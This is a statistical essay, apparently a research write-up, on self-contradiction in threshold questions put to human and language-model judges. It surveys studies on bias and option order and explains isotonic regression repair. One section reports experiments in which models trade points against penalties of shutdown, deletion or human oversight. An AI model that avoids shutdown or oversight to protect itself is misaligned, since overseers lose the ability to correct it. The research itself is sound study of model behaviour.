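A questioner can ask about a threshold of 0.6 as "is the value above 0.6?" or "is the value at most 0.6?", and a yes to one means the same as a no to the other. Some judges lean toward yes whatever the question. Suppose such a judge agrees with any statement that is false by less than 0.08. If the value is 0.65, the judge agrees both that it is above 0.7 and that it is at most 0.6. If every rung uses "above", the lean only moves the switch point from 0.65 to 0.73. If the questioner mixes the wordings, perhaps to guard against yes-saying, the lean can produce violations when it is larger than half the gap between adjacent rungs.

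A lean toward no causes the same violation when the wordings are swapped, because the judge then denies both "above 0.6" and "at most 0.7". Asking both wordings at one threshold tests for either lean, because a consistent judge says yes to exactly one of them.

People tend to answer yes in surveys. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate by Krosnick that the effect is around 10%. Braun tested five language models for the same bias by asking them questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed. In English, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes-or-no question made the models reject the first option 31% to 203% more often. Braun found no clear pattern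 in German or Polish, and concluded that in English the models lean toward "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

Braun's own counts don't support that conclusion for the "disagree" wording. Answering no to "do you disagree that this clause is valid?" is a vote for the first option, valid, and all five models chose the first option less often with this wording than with the neutral one. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the "agree" and "disagree" wordings for each of the 3,394 English questions, so its yeses to the two wordings should add up to 3,394.

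| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the models said yes 20% to 30% too often, which looks like ordinary yes-saying, and GPT-4o was almost even. The extra rejections on the plain yes-or-no question may have another cause, such as the neutral version always naming the same option first. The direction a given model leans on a threshold question therefore has to be measured, and Braun's models are all from 2024 or early 2025.

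Other differences in wording can matter even more than "above" and "at most". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss in each of 138 scenarios. They put each question in nine ways, including negated questions, requests to agree or disagree, and lettered options in either order. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict in all nine versions. The models included some very weak ones, such as GPT-2, and no reasoning models. Four versions accounted for about two thirds of the dissenting answers, and without them the verdicts were unanimous in about a third of cases. GPT-4 was much more consistent than most, with at least seven of its nine verdicts agreeing in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

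For the simplest wording, six of the 15 models gave the same answer in at least 127 scenarios. A judge that says yes, or no, to every rung produces a ladder without violations. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports a related habit: several small models, asked to choose between hotel rooms, consistently picked whichever room came first. If a ladder always offers "above" first, such a judge answers "above" on every rung and looks perfectly consistent. When the order of the options is randomized on each rung, the same judge's answers are as random as coin flips, and nearly every nine-rung ladder contains a violation.

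Reusens and colleagues also varied the information they gave the larger models about the traveller. Examples of the traveller choosing the cheaper room lowered the price that a model would implicitly pay for features such as a harbour view, and examples of expensive choices raised it. A starting price has a similar effect, but a shift in the switch point is a bias only if its cause should have been irrelevant. Earlier choices are good evidence of what a traveller wants, so a model that ignored them would be a worse assistant.

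Judges can also misread the thresholds. If a ladder replaces "above 0.7" with "is the plan good?" and the judge calls anything above 0.5 good, it will say that a plan at 0.55 is good but not above 0.6. A numerical threshold can also be misread if it doubles as a pass mark, or if the judge takes "above 0.5" to mean "more good than bad". Direct tests of this on ladders are hard to find, but the labels on a scale do affect language models. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges' scores shifted when the scoring guide listed the scores in a different order or named them with letters or Roman numerals. Repeating the questions would partly average out the fluctuations in Thurstone's law, but it would not correct a threshold that the judge always reads too strictly.

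### Rungs shown together or apart

Economists also use a ladder to measure attitudes to risk. They offer people a choice between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts, and look for the amount at which people stop gambling. Someone who chooses the gamble over a sure 8 tokens in effect values it at more than 8. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They put each of the eleven offers to each model 50 times, fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices and took the point where it crossed 50% as the switch point.

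They then changed details that should make no difference. The model saw all eleven offers in one context or each in a separate one, the gamble came first or second, and the answer had to be a letter, free text or structured data. These are the largest differences between switch points, in tokens:

| Model | Together or apart | Order of options | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.459 | 0.950 | 0.431 |
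| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger figures mean less stability, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four. (A sentence in the paper calls it "substantially more stable than the other models", which contradicts the paper's definition of the measure.)

The offers are one token apart, so a shift in the switch point must exceed one token to reverse two answers. Changing the order of the options shifts it by 0.950 tokens, which is slightly too little alone. Changing the presentation shifts it by 1.459 tokens, so someone who showed Opus 5 some offers together and others separately could see it refuse the gamble at one amount and take it at a higher one. Both amounts would have to fall between the two switch points, which is the case for a little under half of the possible positions of a shift that size. The experiment kept the presentation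 fixed within each ladder, and its fitted curve allows only one crossing, so these figures contain no violations.

In the paper's later tests, Mikaelson and colleagues did check for reversals. They counted one when the rate of choosing the sure amount fell as that amount rose, by more than 5 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. They excluded a ladder from the analysis if it had a reversal, if the model never switched, or if the model got an obvious choice wrong at the end of the scale. Across seven families of models and 21 situations, 16 of 147 ladders failed these checks for the older models and 6 for the newer ones. Reversals account for an unknown part of those failures.

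The small model Qwen3-8B had reversals in three of its ladders, all after the researchers told it that the tokens would determine something about an AI, such as how strongly that AI's answers would be steered toward helpfulness. Reversals in these rates mean more than a contradiction in one set of answers, because independent errors can cause such a contradiction but leave the response curve falling throughout. If the curve still rises somewhere after many repetitions, the judge must be treating one rung differently from another.

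The zeros for three of the models are less reassuring for someone who wants to grade plans, because a gamble over tokens has an expected value, here 10, and a model that computes it will give the same answers however the offers appear. Mikaelson and colleagues think this is why newer models are so stable. Consistent with this, early OpenAI models came closer to 10 when they saw the offers together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

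In three realistic scenarios that left open whether to maximise a quantity or be careful with it, irrelevant changes to the prompt moved the switch point by 0.15 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. If such changes occur between rungs, shifts of this size can reverse neighbouring answers on a ladder with steps of 0.1. When the scenario included an explicit drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing, the shifts were at most 0.06.

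The order of the options can also affect whether a model answers at all. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a question about an AI's freedom to act without human review in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, and in 1% when the sure option came first. Refusals like these leave gaps in a ladder, and a violation may go undetected as a result.

### A different case on every rung

When each rung has its own debate, the judge hears different arguments on different rungs. Suppose a plan has a hidden saving that would raise the judge's value by 0.1 and a hidden risk that would lower it by 0.1. After hearing about both, the judge would settle on 0.65. In the debate over 0.7, only the saving comes up, so the value is 0.75 and the answer is yes. In the debate over 0.6, only the risk comes up, so the value is 0.55 and the answer is no. The answers contradict each other because each debate left out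 either the saving or the risk, even though the judge weighed everything correctly and made no random error.

A language model that reasons aloud can change its own answer by framing the question differently. One scenario used by Mikaelson and colleagues asks a pension manager to choose between a fund that returns a steady 5% a year and one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. In one run, Claude Opus 5 focused on how badly a poor decade would hurt teachers' pensions and chose the steady fund. In another, it argued that 5% fell short of what the pension fund was likely to need and chose the gamble.

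Models also sometimes changed their method of calculation. The gamble's simple average return is 7% a year, but if the money compounds for ten years, the average final sum corresponds to about 8% a year. A model that used the simple average when the steady fund paid 7.3%, and compounding when it paid 7.8%, would refuse the gamble at the lower figure and take it at the higher one. Mikaelson and colleagues found 82 responses with specialised calculations of this kind, 74 of them on the pension question. Several models that were consistent elsewhere failed the check for reversals on that question. The paper does not establish that the change of method caused these failures, and there were too few such responses to account for every reversal.

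In a real debate, debaters also choose their arguments strategically. A debater who defends "above 0.9" has to answer every minor flaw, while one who defends "above 0.3" only has to show that the plan basically works, so the judge may hear about the minor flaws only on the high rungs. This makes high rungs harder to affirm and violations less likely. But violations become more likely when the stronger case for the plan appears on a higher rung, for instance because the low rungs came first and a debater found a good argument late.

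## How often people and language models contradict themselves

Most of the evidence about people comes from economists, who use ladders to measure how willing someone is to take risks. The best-known version is a list of ten choices that Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Each row offers a choice between a safe gamble, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Within each row, both gambles have the same chance of paying their larger prize, and that chance rises in steps of 10 percentage points, from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

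If the larger prize comes up, the risky gamble pays $1.85 more than the safe one. Otherwise it pays $1.50 less. The risky gamble becomes more attractive with each row because the larger prize becomes more likely. Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the safe gamble in the first four rows and the risky one from the fifth row on. More cautious people switch later.

Each row is in effect a question about whether the participant needs better odds than these to take the risk, and choosing the safe gamble means yes. A violation is taking the risky gamble in one row and the safe one in a later row, where the odds are better. In Holt and Laury's own experiment, 13.2% of participants did this, and the share fell to 5.5% when the prizes were larger.

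Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, pooled 54 replications of the task, with about 7,000 participants, to compare men with women. Their slides on the same project cover 5,237 participants whose choices they had row by row. Of these, 913 (17.4%) were inconsistent. The rate was 16.2% among men and 18.5% among women.

This figure is slightly higher than the violation rate, because Filippin and Crosetto also count people as inconsistent if they never choose the risky gamble. Such a person prefers a certain $2.00 to a certain $3.85 in the last row, which is almost surely a mistake, but ten identical answers contain no violation. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it lacks 40 of the 94 eligible studies, whose researchers did not respond or did not share their data.

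A rate of 17% could come from very different groups of people. In the noise model, it would fit a population in which everyone has random error a little smaller than the gap between two rows. It would also fit a population in which 82% of people have a clear switch point and never make an error, while the other 18% have no switch point and flip a coin on every row.

Inconsistent choices are more common in experiments outside the laboratory, and most common in developing countries, where participants often have less schooling. The task itself seems partly responsible. In *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, Yu, Zhang and Zuo found that a substantial proportion of people switch back and forth, and that a nudge reduced the switching and improved the quality of decisions by their measure. The contradictions that the nudge removed were probably not part of the participants'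 attitudes to risk.

### Lists, separate screens and software that forbids contradictions

Participants in these experiments usually see all the rows at once, so they can notice a contradiction and avoid it. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, tested the effect of showing the rows together. In each of twenty rows, participants chose between a safe gamble, with an even chance of paying $10 or $5, and a risky one that paid $15 or nothing. The risky gamble's chance of paying rose from 5% to 100% over the twenty rows. More participants switched back and forth in the experiment that showed each row on its own screen, in random order, than in the one that showed the whole list on one screen.

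Brown and Healy also tested which format gives truer answers. Some participants were paid for a randomly drawn row, as is usual in such experiments. Others knew from the start that only the fourteenth row would count, which gave them a good reason to choose what they really wanted there. The two groups' choices in that row differed significantly when the rows appeared in a list, but not when they appeared on separate screens (p = 0.697). Brown and Healy concluded that people's preferences really do contain the contradictions that appear on separate screens, and that consistent answers on a list don't prove that preferences are consistent.

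The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the first. The experiment with separate screens also shuffled the rows, which can produce contradictions because earlier numbers influence later answers. Random error would also produce them, and neither cause is a preference in the ordinary sense. Brown and Healy also assume that the payment rule leaves preferences unchanged, which they say they cannot test.

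The two formats did not differ significantly in how often people chose the risky gamble overall. The equivalent on a ladder of quality thresholds would be similar average count readings, but more violations when the judge answers each rung separately.

Software can rule out violations. It might ask participants only for the row where they want to switch, or stop at the first change and fill in the remaining rows. The second method can turn random error into bias. The noisy judge from earlier had a value of 0.65, an error of 0.1 and a ladder of nine rungs. If the judge answers all nine, the count reading averages 0.65. If the software starts at 0.1 and stops at the first no, the reading averages about 0.63, because a mistaken no ends the ladder early and later answers can't offset it. If it starts at 0.9 and stops at the first yes, the average is about 0.67. The software records no violations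 in either case.

A milder program points out the contradiction and asks the participant to look again. The final answers then contain few or no contradictions, so a researcher who wants to know how often people contradict themselves has to keep the first answers too.

The same problem arises in household surveys about income, inflation or share prices. Some ask for the percent chance that next year's income will exceed each of several amounts, which is a ladder with probability answers. Others ask people to divide 100 points among ranges. Suppose someone gives 20 points to inflation below 2%, 50 points to 2–4% and 30 points to anything higher. This implies an 80% chance of inflation above 2% and a 30% chance of inflation above 4%. The second number can never exceed the first, because the first includes it, so answers in this format satisfy the rule however confused the respondents are.

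### Forecasts for successive years

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on a ladder of dates instead of thresholds. They wrote 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record or the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest. They asked each question separately for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The models reasoned step by step and gave a number for each date, and the researchers took the median of three answers.

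They called a violation strong if its rank score, (1 − ρ)/2, was above 0.2. Here are three possible sets of forecasts for the 100-metre record, in seconds:

| 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 2040 | Contradiction? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.57 | 9.55 | 9.56 | 9.54 | 9.53 | yes | 0.05 |
| 9.58 | 9.58 | 9.58 | 9.58 | 9.50 | no | 0.15 |
| 9.55 | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.56 | 9.50 | yes | 0.30 |

In the top row, the forecast record gets slower between 2028 and 2032, which is impossible, but the score is far below the cutoff. The middle row contains no contradiction, but it scores higher because repeated forecasts lower the rank correlation. Only the bottom row counts as a strong violation. The cutoff keeps consistent forecasts with repeated values out of the count, but it also excludes small reversals.

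At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. The share of questions with any reversal must be at least as high, and is probably higher. GPT-4's figure is eight of the 50 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 29%. The average scores were 0.23 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.11 for GPT-4, but these mix contradictions with harmless repetition.

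At temperature 0.5, which makes the models' answers more random, the rates were lower, at 26% and 12%. One likely reason is that the researchers took the median of six answers instead of three, which removes more of the random error. The temperature and the number of answers changed together, so their effects can't be separated, and for GPT-4 the difference is only two questions.

The control experiment described earlier, in which randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong discrepancies, did not use the date questions. For a few date questions, the researchers plotted six GPT-4 answers for each year. In some cases a consistent series fits within the spread of answers, so random error might explain the contradiction, but in at least one case no consistent series fits.

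Fluri and colleagues consider even this test too lenient. Suppose a model places the record between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. Some pairs of values from these ranges are consistent, but the upper end rises, although a record time can only fall. The same reasoning applies to a judge who gives a range for each rung.

Another of their tests is closer to a threshold question. They asked separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not, which should add up to 100%. For example, they asked whether over half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and whether half or less would be. Over 175 pairs, the sum was off by more than 20 percentage points for 52.6% of pairs with GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% with GPT-4. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst failures came from misreading the negation.

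When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both, its rate on this test fell to 2.9%, but its rate of strong discrepancies between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rise could be chance, but there was no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction had reduced the other.

### Bail decisions

In the same paper, Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. They wrote ten variants of each suspect's record, five more serious and five less serious, for example by adding earlier crimes or changing a felony to a misdemeanour. At temperature 0, the model's decision moved in the wrong direction for 78 suspects, or 5%.

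Most of the 78 wrong moves were to or from "undecided", which the model could also give as an answer. Only three suspects went from denial to approval with a worse record, and seven went from approval to denial with a better one, so outright reversals affected 0.6% of suspects. The paper's main text describes the 78 cases as denials that changed when the record got worse, which makes reversals seem more common than they were. At temperature 0.5 there were 21 wrong moves, two of them outright reversals.

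Even the 0.6% figure is on the high side, because the researchers counted a suspect if just one of the ten variants was bad. However, it leaves out any contradictions between variants, since they compared each variant only with the original record.

Fluri and colleagues think the rate is low because each case consists of a few simple facts, so the model can follow a simple rule. But a poor rule for deciding bail, such as giving nearly every suspect the same answer, would also produce few contradictions.

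### Payments for waiting, walking and pain

In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had six language models accept or decline offers on behalf of a user. Each offer paid the user between €0.10 and €1,000 for a discomfort, such as waiting an extra hour, walking five kilometres, going hungry for a while or taking an electric shock. Each offer had its own prompt, which every model answered yes or no five times at temperature 1. A model that accepts €9 for an hour's wait should also accept €10.

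Cedro and colleagues describe most of the boundaries between no and yes as sharp and monotonic, meaning that a higher payment doesn't make acceptance less likely, but they don't report how often answers violated this pattern. Exceptions include Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose answers about electric shocks were noisy. Mixtral 8x22B refused every payment for shocks, so its answers about them could not contradict each other.

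The paper describes genuine reversals, in which some models tended to reject €10, €100 and €1,000 but accept nearby amounts. The pattern was clearest for DeepSeek-V3 with waiting times and Llama 3.3 with delayed meals. The prompt spelled out each payment in euros and cents, so round sums may have stood out by their wording as well as their size. Because these rejections recur at particular amounts, they are not independent errors, and asking five times does not remove them.

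Every model also turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, for instance by refusing €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, the models often answered that such an offer was suspicious. People behave similarly, perhaps because they suspect a hidden drawback. A model that refuses €1,000 for no wait but accepts it for a longer one seems to contradict itself on a ladder of waiting times. Its answers may still be consistent if the offer itself changes what the model assumes the user is getting into, because the questions then differ in more than waiting time.

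Asking the models to reason step by step reduced both habits in the waiting scenario. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o stopped refusing free money, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it less often. But the boundary between no and yes became noisier for all the models. Reasoning could therefore remove a large contradiction at a round number and add small ones near the switch point. We can't tell which effect is larger without a count of violations.

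Cedro and colleagues summarized each ladder by fitting an S-shaped curve and taking the payment at which it crosses 50%. For an hour's wait, this price was €0.20 for Gemini and €11.09 for Claude, with a standard deviation of €0.70 for Claude when they resampled the answers. The fit assumes that acceptance rises with the payment, and it gives a price even if some answers contradict each other. A small standard deviation means that the crossing point is stable, but a model could still refuse €100 every time while accepting smaller and larger payments.

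### Penalties of increasing intensity

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five of the six themes, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers tested each model 50 times at each intensity, in separate calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the deletion series as a judge without violations would, choosing 3 when the intensity was 4 or less and avoiding it from 5 up.

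In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and theme, the intensity had a statistically significant relation to the model's choices. In these combinations, the share of three-point choices tended to move in one direction as the intensity rose. It could still move the other way between two neighbouring intensities, so the count of 23 is neither a violation rate nor a consistency rate.

The paper's label "unstable" comes closer to describing a violation. Mikaelson and colleagues applied it to 22 combinations (45.8%) because the share of choices changed direction along the scale or followed some other irregular pattern. In their results for individual combinations, 17 of these 22 were also among the 23 with a significant relation. The two labels overlap so much because they measure different things.

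The paper's rule for labelling a model unstable makes no allowance for sampling error. If a model chooses 3 half of the time, its measured share in 50 calls will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. A model whose true chance of choosing 3 falls smoothly from 95% at intensity 0 to 5% at intensity 10 has no reversal, but its sampled shares would show a reversal in about 70% of such experiments, and it would then count as unstable under the paper's rule.

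Another 21 combinations showed minimal change. Gemini Pro 1.5, for example, never changed its behaviour in any theme. Contradictions had little opportunity to appear in these combinations, so including them lowers the rate of instability. Of the 27 combinations in which the choices did change, 22 were unstable. That is 81%, compared with 46% of all 48 combinations. A quality ladder raises the same question of which cases to count if the judge affirms every rung or denies every rung for many of the plans.

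### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Who answered | What varied along the ladder | Rungs together or apart | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Holt and Laury's experiment | odds of the larger prize, 10 rows | together | switching back to the safe gamble | 13.2% |
| People, replications pooled by Filippin and Crosetto | odds of the larger prize | usually together | switching back, or never taking the risk | 17.4% |
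| GPT-3.5-turbo, Fluri and colleagues | year, 5 dates | apart | rank score above 0.2, medians of 3 answers | 42% |
| GPT-4, same test | year, 5 dates | apart | same | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, bail test | seriousness of the record | apart | any wrong move / outright reversal | 5% / 0.6% |
| Six models, Cedro and colleagues | payment, €0.10 to €1,000 | apart | reversals described but not counted | none given |
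| Eight models, *Beyond Mimicry* | intensity, 0 to 10 | apart | irregular shares over 50 calls | 46% |

The similarity between GPT-4's 16% and the 17.4% for people means very little because the rates were measured differently. People gave one answer per row, usually with the whole list in front of them, and counted as inconsistent after a single reversal. GPT-4 answered the question for each date without seeing the others, which makes contradictions more likely, but taking the median of several answers and ignoring small reversals both lower its rate.

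The method of counting can change the rate greatly even if the judge stays the same. The noisy judge with a value of 0.65 and an error of 0.1 commits a violation on 19.6% of nine-rung ladders. If a researcher asks each question three times and keeps the majority answer, the rate falls to about 7%. If the researcher asks each question 50 times and looks for any reversal in the share of yeses, the rate is a little under 4%. Averaging doesn't always help this much. A judge who says yes half the time on every rung will show a reversal in nearly every experiment, however many times the researcher repeats the questions, because chance alone decides whether the share of yeses rises or falls from one rung to the next.

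The tests also differ in how far apart their rungs are, which affects how often random error produces a violation. There is no common unit for comparing steps such as ten percentage points in the odds of a gamble, four years in the history of a sports record and one point of "oversight".

None of the experiments in the table asked a judge whether a plan, an essay or an answer was above a stated level of quality. A gamble's average payment can be calculated, and the forecasts concern quantities with known past values, but quality has no such reference point. Judges might therefore be noisier on a quality ladder, or they might give the same answer on most rungs and hardly contradict themselves.

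Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments. GPT-4 was more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on the same 50 questions, and people switched back more often when the same twenty choices appeared on separate screens in random order. To compare people with language models this way, a researcher would have to give both the same ladder, ask each rung separately, and count violations in the individual answers before averaging or correcting them.

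## Isotonic repair: finding the nearest consistent answers

Someone who has run nine debates and found a contradiction among the verdicts will usually want to repair the answers rather than throw them away. The standard method is isotonic regression, which finds the consistent answers closest to the ones the judge gave. Write y₁ to y₉ for the judge's answers, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability in between. The repaired answers x₁ to x₉ are the numbers that minimise

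(y₁ − x₁)² + (y₂ − x₂)² + … + (y₉ − x₉)²

under the condition that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ x₉. They can be fractions even if every original answer was a plain yes or no. Unlike models with cut-points, the method assumes nothing about the response curve except that it never rises.

The procedure for finding these numbers goes back to Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955), in *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. They considered a series of events whose probabilities cannot rise from one to the next, although the observed frequencies sometimes do. One application was bioassay, which measures the strength of a drug by its effect on living things. Ayer and colleagues looked for the probabilities that make the observed counts most likely. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, point out that this gives the same result as least squares when every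 event has the same number of trials.

### Pooling the answers that clash

The procedure goes up the ladder and looks for an answer that is higher than the one before it. It replaces the two with their average and treats them as a single block from then on. If the new block is higher than the answer before it, the procedure merges those as well, and it continues until no answer is higher than the one before it.

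The nine-rung ladder from the beginning has yeses up to 0.5, a no at 0.6, a yes at 0.7 and noes after that:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.

The only rise is from 0.6 to 0.7, so both answers become 0.5. The answer before them is 1 and the answer after them is 0, so the repair is finished:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.

Ladder C from the comparison of violation measures takes more steps to repair. It has yeses up to 0.4, noes at 0.5 and 0.6, yeses at 0.7 and 0.8, and a no at 0.9. The answers rise from 0 on rung 0.6 to 1 on rung 0.7, so the repair replaces both with their average, 0.5. This is higher than the 0 on rung 0.5, so that rung joins the block and the average drops to 1/3. The 1 on rung 0.8 is higher than 1/3, so that rung joins too, and all four rungs end at 0.5.

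Two neighbouring answers in the wrong order must end up equal. If a fit leaves a gap between them, at least one of two changes, slightly lowering the first or slightly raising the second, would bring it closer to the judge's answers without breaking the order, so it can't be the best fit. When a group of answers has to share one number, the best choice is their average, because it has the smallest total squared distance to them.

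### The estimated value stays the same

Replacing a group of numbers with their average leaves their sum unchanged. The answers on the nine-rung ladder add up to 6 before and after the repair, so the count reading is 0.65 both times. The same holds for probability answers and the trapezoid estimate of the mean, as long as the rungs are evenly spaced and carry equal weight.

Someone who only wants the value can therefore skip the repair. For the noisy judge with a value of 0.65 and an error of 0.1, the count reading had a standard deviation of about 0.075, and isotonic repair of every ladder would not change it.

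The repair does change the curve. If we read the repaired answers as probabilities, the plan has a 50% chance of being above 0.6 and a 50% chance of being above 0.7, so it has no chance of lying between them. Half of the probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, and the other half is between 0.7 and 0.8. The mean of 0.65 falls in the gap. This is an implausible description of what the judge believes about the plan.

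Repair helps someone who needs the answer on a particular rung. On the four rungs from 0.5 to 0.8, the correct answers are yes, yes, no, no. The total squared distance between the noisy judge's answers and the correct ones averages 0.75 before repair and 0.53 after. All of the improvement comes from ladders that contain a violation, because repair doesn't change ladders whose answers are wrong but consistent.

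### Flipping or sorting the answers instead

Two other repairs keep every answer a plain yes or no. One flips as few answers as possible. The other sorts the answers, so that all the yeses come first. The three ladders A, B and C each have six yeses. A is the one with the single contradiction between 0.6 and 0.7, and B denies "above 0.1" but affirms every rung from 0.2 to 0.7. This is what each repair gives for the value and for the question "is it above 0.7?":

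| Ladder | Isotonic repair | Sorting | Fewest flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65, 50% | 0.65, no | 0.55, no, or 0.75, yes |
| B | 0.65, 86% | 0.65, no | 0.75, yes |
| C | 0.65, 50% | 0.65, no | 0.45, no, or 0.85, yes |

On A, flipping one answer leaves the earlier tie between 0.55 and 0.75. On C the tie is between 0.45 and 0.85, which are nearly half the scale apart. In both cases the isotonic answers, which are the least-squares fit, are the average of the two tied repairs at each rung.

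Flipping does better on B, where the judge probably misread the question at 0.1. Changing that answer to yes gives a value of 0.75. Isotonic repair spreads the mistake over seven rungs and gives each a probability of 6/7, or 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that the plan is worth less than 0.1. It also leaves the value at 0.65, so the misreading still lowers the value by the full 0.1.

Sorting turns all three ladders into the same one, with yeses up to 0.6 and noes from 0.7. For yes-or-no answers, sorting is equivalent to the count reading because only the number of yeses matters. For probabilities, the result depends on each value. The answers 70%, 80%, 50% and 60% become 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% after sorting, and 75%, 75%, 55% and 55% after isotonic repair. Both methods keep the sum the same, but sorting moves the answers further from the judge's original ones.

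Sorting is common in a neighbouring field, the estimation of percentiles. Chang (2025), in *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression*, works with school data, where the task is to estimate 100 percentiles of pupils' test scores given their earlier scores. If a program estimates each percentile separately, the 60th can come out below the 59th. Chang calls sorting the standard remedy and credits it to a 2010 paper by Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon. (Chang's word for it is "isotonization", but it is a different operation from isotonic regression.)

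Chang objects that sorted estimates are no longer the best fit to the data under the original criterion, and that when most cases need correcting, sorting amounts to reconstruction. The second objection also applies to ladders, because if a judge's answers are mostly out of order, the repaired answers depend more on the method than on the judge.

Chang's alternative method estimates all the percentiles together and prevents crossings from the start. In a simulation where the true percentiles were known, its typical error was 3.56 points, compared with 1.12 for estimating the percentiles separately and then sorting them. Sorting also puts the percentiles in the right order, so the need for consistency can't explain the joint method's larger error, although Chang describes the difference as accuracy given up to get valid estimates.

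### Rungs with different numbers of repeats

If a questioner repeats the questions, some rungs may have more answers than others. Suppose the judge says yes 8 times out of 20 at 0.6 and 4 times out of 5 at 0.7. The plain average of the two frequencies, 40% and 80%, is 60%. Ayer and colleagues instead pool the counts, which gives 12 yeses out of 25, or 48%, on both rungs. This is the same as least squares with each rung weighted by its number of answers.

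With unequal weights, the repair no longer keeps the estimated mean the same. It preserves the total number of yeses, but the sum of the two frequencies falls from 1.20 to 0.96. On a ladder with steps of 0.1, this lowers the estimated mean by 0.024.

The weighting makes sense if the repeats are independent, but not if the judge has a fixed habit, like the models that tended to refuse round sums of money. Twenty repeats of such a habit provide little more evidence than one, but the weights would count them as twenty pieces of evidence and pull the repaired answers on neighbouring rungs toward the mistake.

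Repeated answers also let us check whether the repair is removing random variation or overriding a systematic pattern. To check this for test questions, Hu and colleagues ranked models from weakest to strongest, had each answer every question 20 times, and fitted an isotonic curve to the success rates, assuming that stronger models should succeed at least as often. Their statistic measures how much less likely the observed answers are under this curve than under success rates that don't have to follow the ranking. Using six Qwen3 models, they flagged 56% of the questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 8% in MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

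Suppose the judge says yes 8 times out of 20 at 0.6 and 12 times out of 20 at 0.7. A judge with an even chance of saying yes on both rungs would show a reversal at least that large about 13% of the time, so pooling them at 50% is reasonable. If the counts are 2 and 18, the reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance. Isotonic repair still gives 50% on both rungs, but that doesn't describe the judge's behaviour on either.

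### What the repair guarantees

Isotonic repair comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on where the errors came from. Call the correct answers c. They might be the plain yeses and noes that fit the true value, or the true probabilities for each rung, and in either case they never rise along the ladder. Then

|c − x|² ≤ |c − y|² − |x − y|²,

where |c − x|² is the total squared distance between the correct answers and the repaired ones. The repair never increases the total squared error, and it reduces it by at least the squared distance that the answers moved.

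The inequality has a geometric proof. Any weighted average of two ladders that never rise also never rises, so the straight line between two consistent ladders stays within the consistent set. The line from the repaired answers x to the original answers y must therefore form an angle of at least 90° with the line from x to the correct answers c. If the angle were smaller, a short step from x toward c would reach a consistent ladder closer to y than x is, but x is the nearest one. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

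In the nine-rung example, two answers moved by 0.5 each, so the squared error has to fall by at least 0.5. If the true value is 0.55, one answer was wrong and the error falls from 1 to 0.5. If it is 0.65, two answers were wrong and the error falls from 2 to 0.5.

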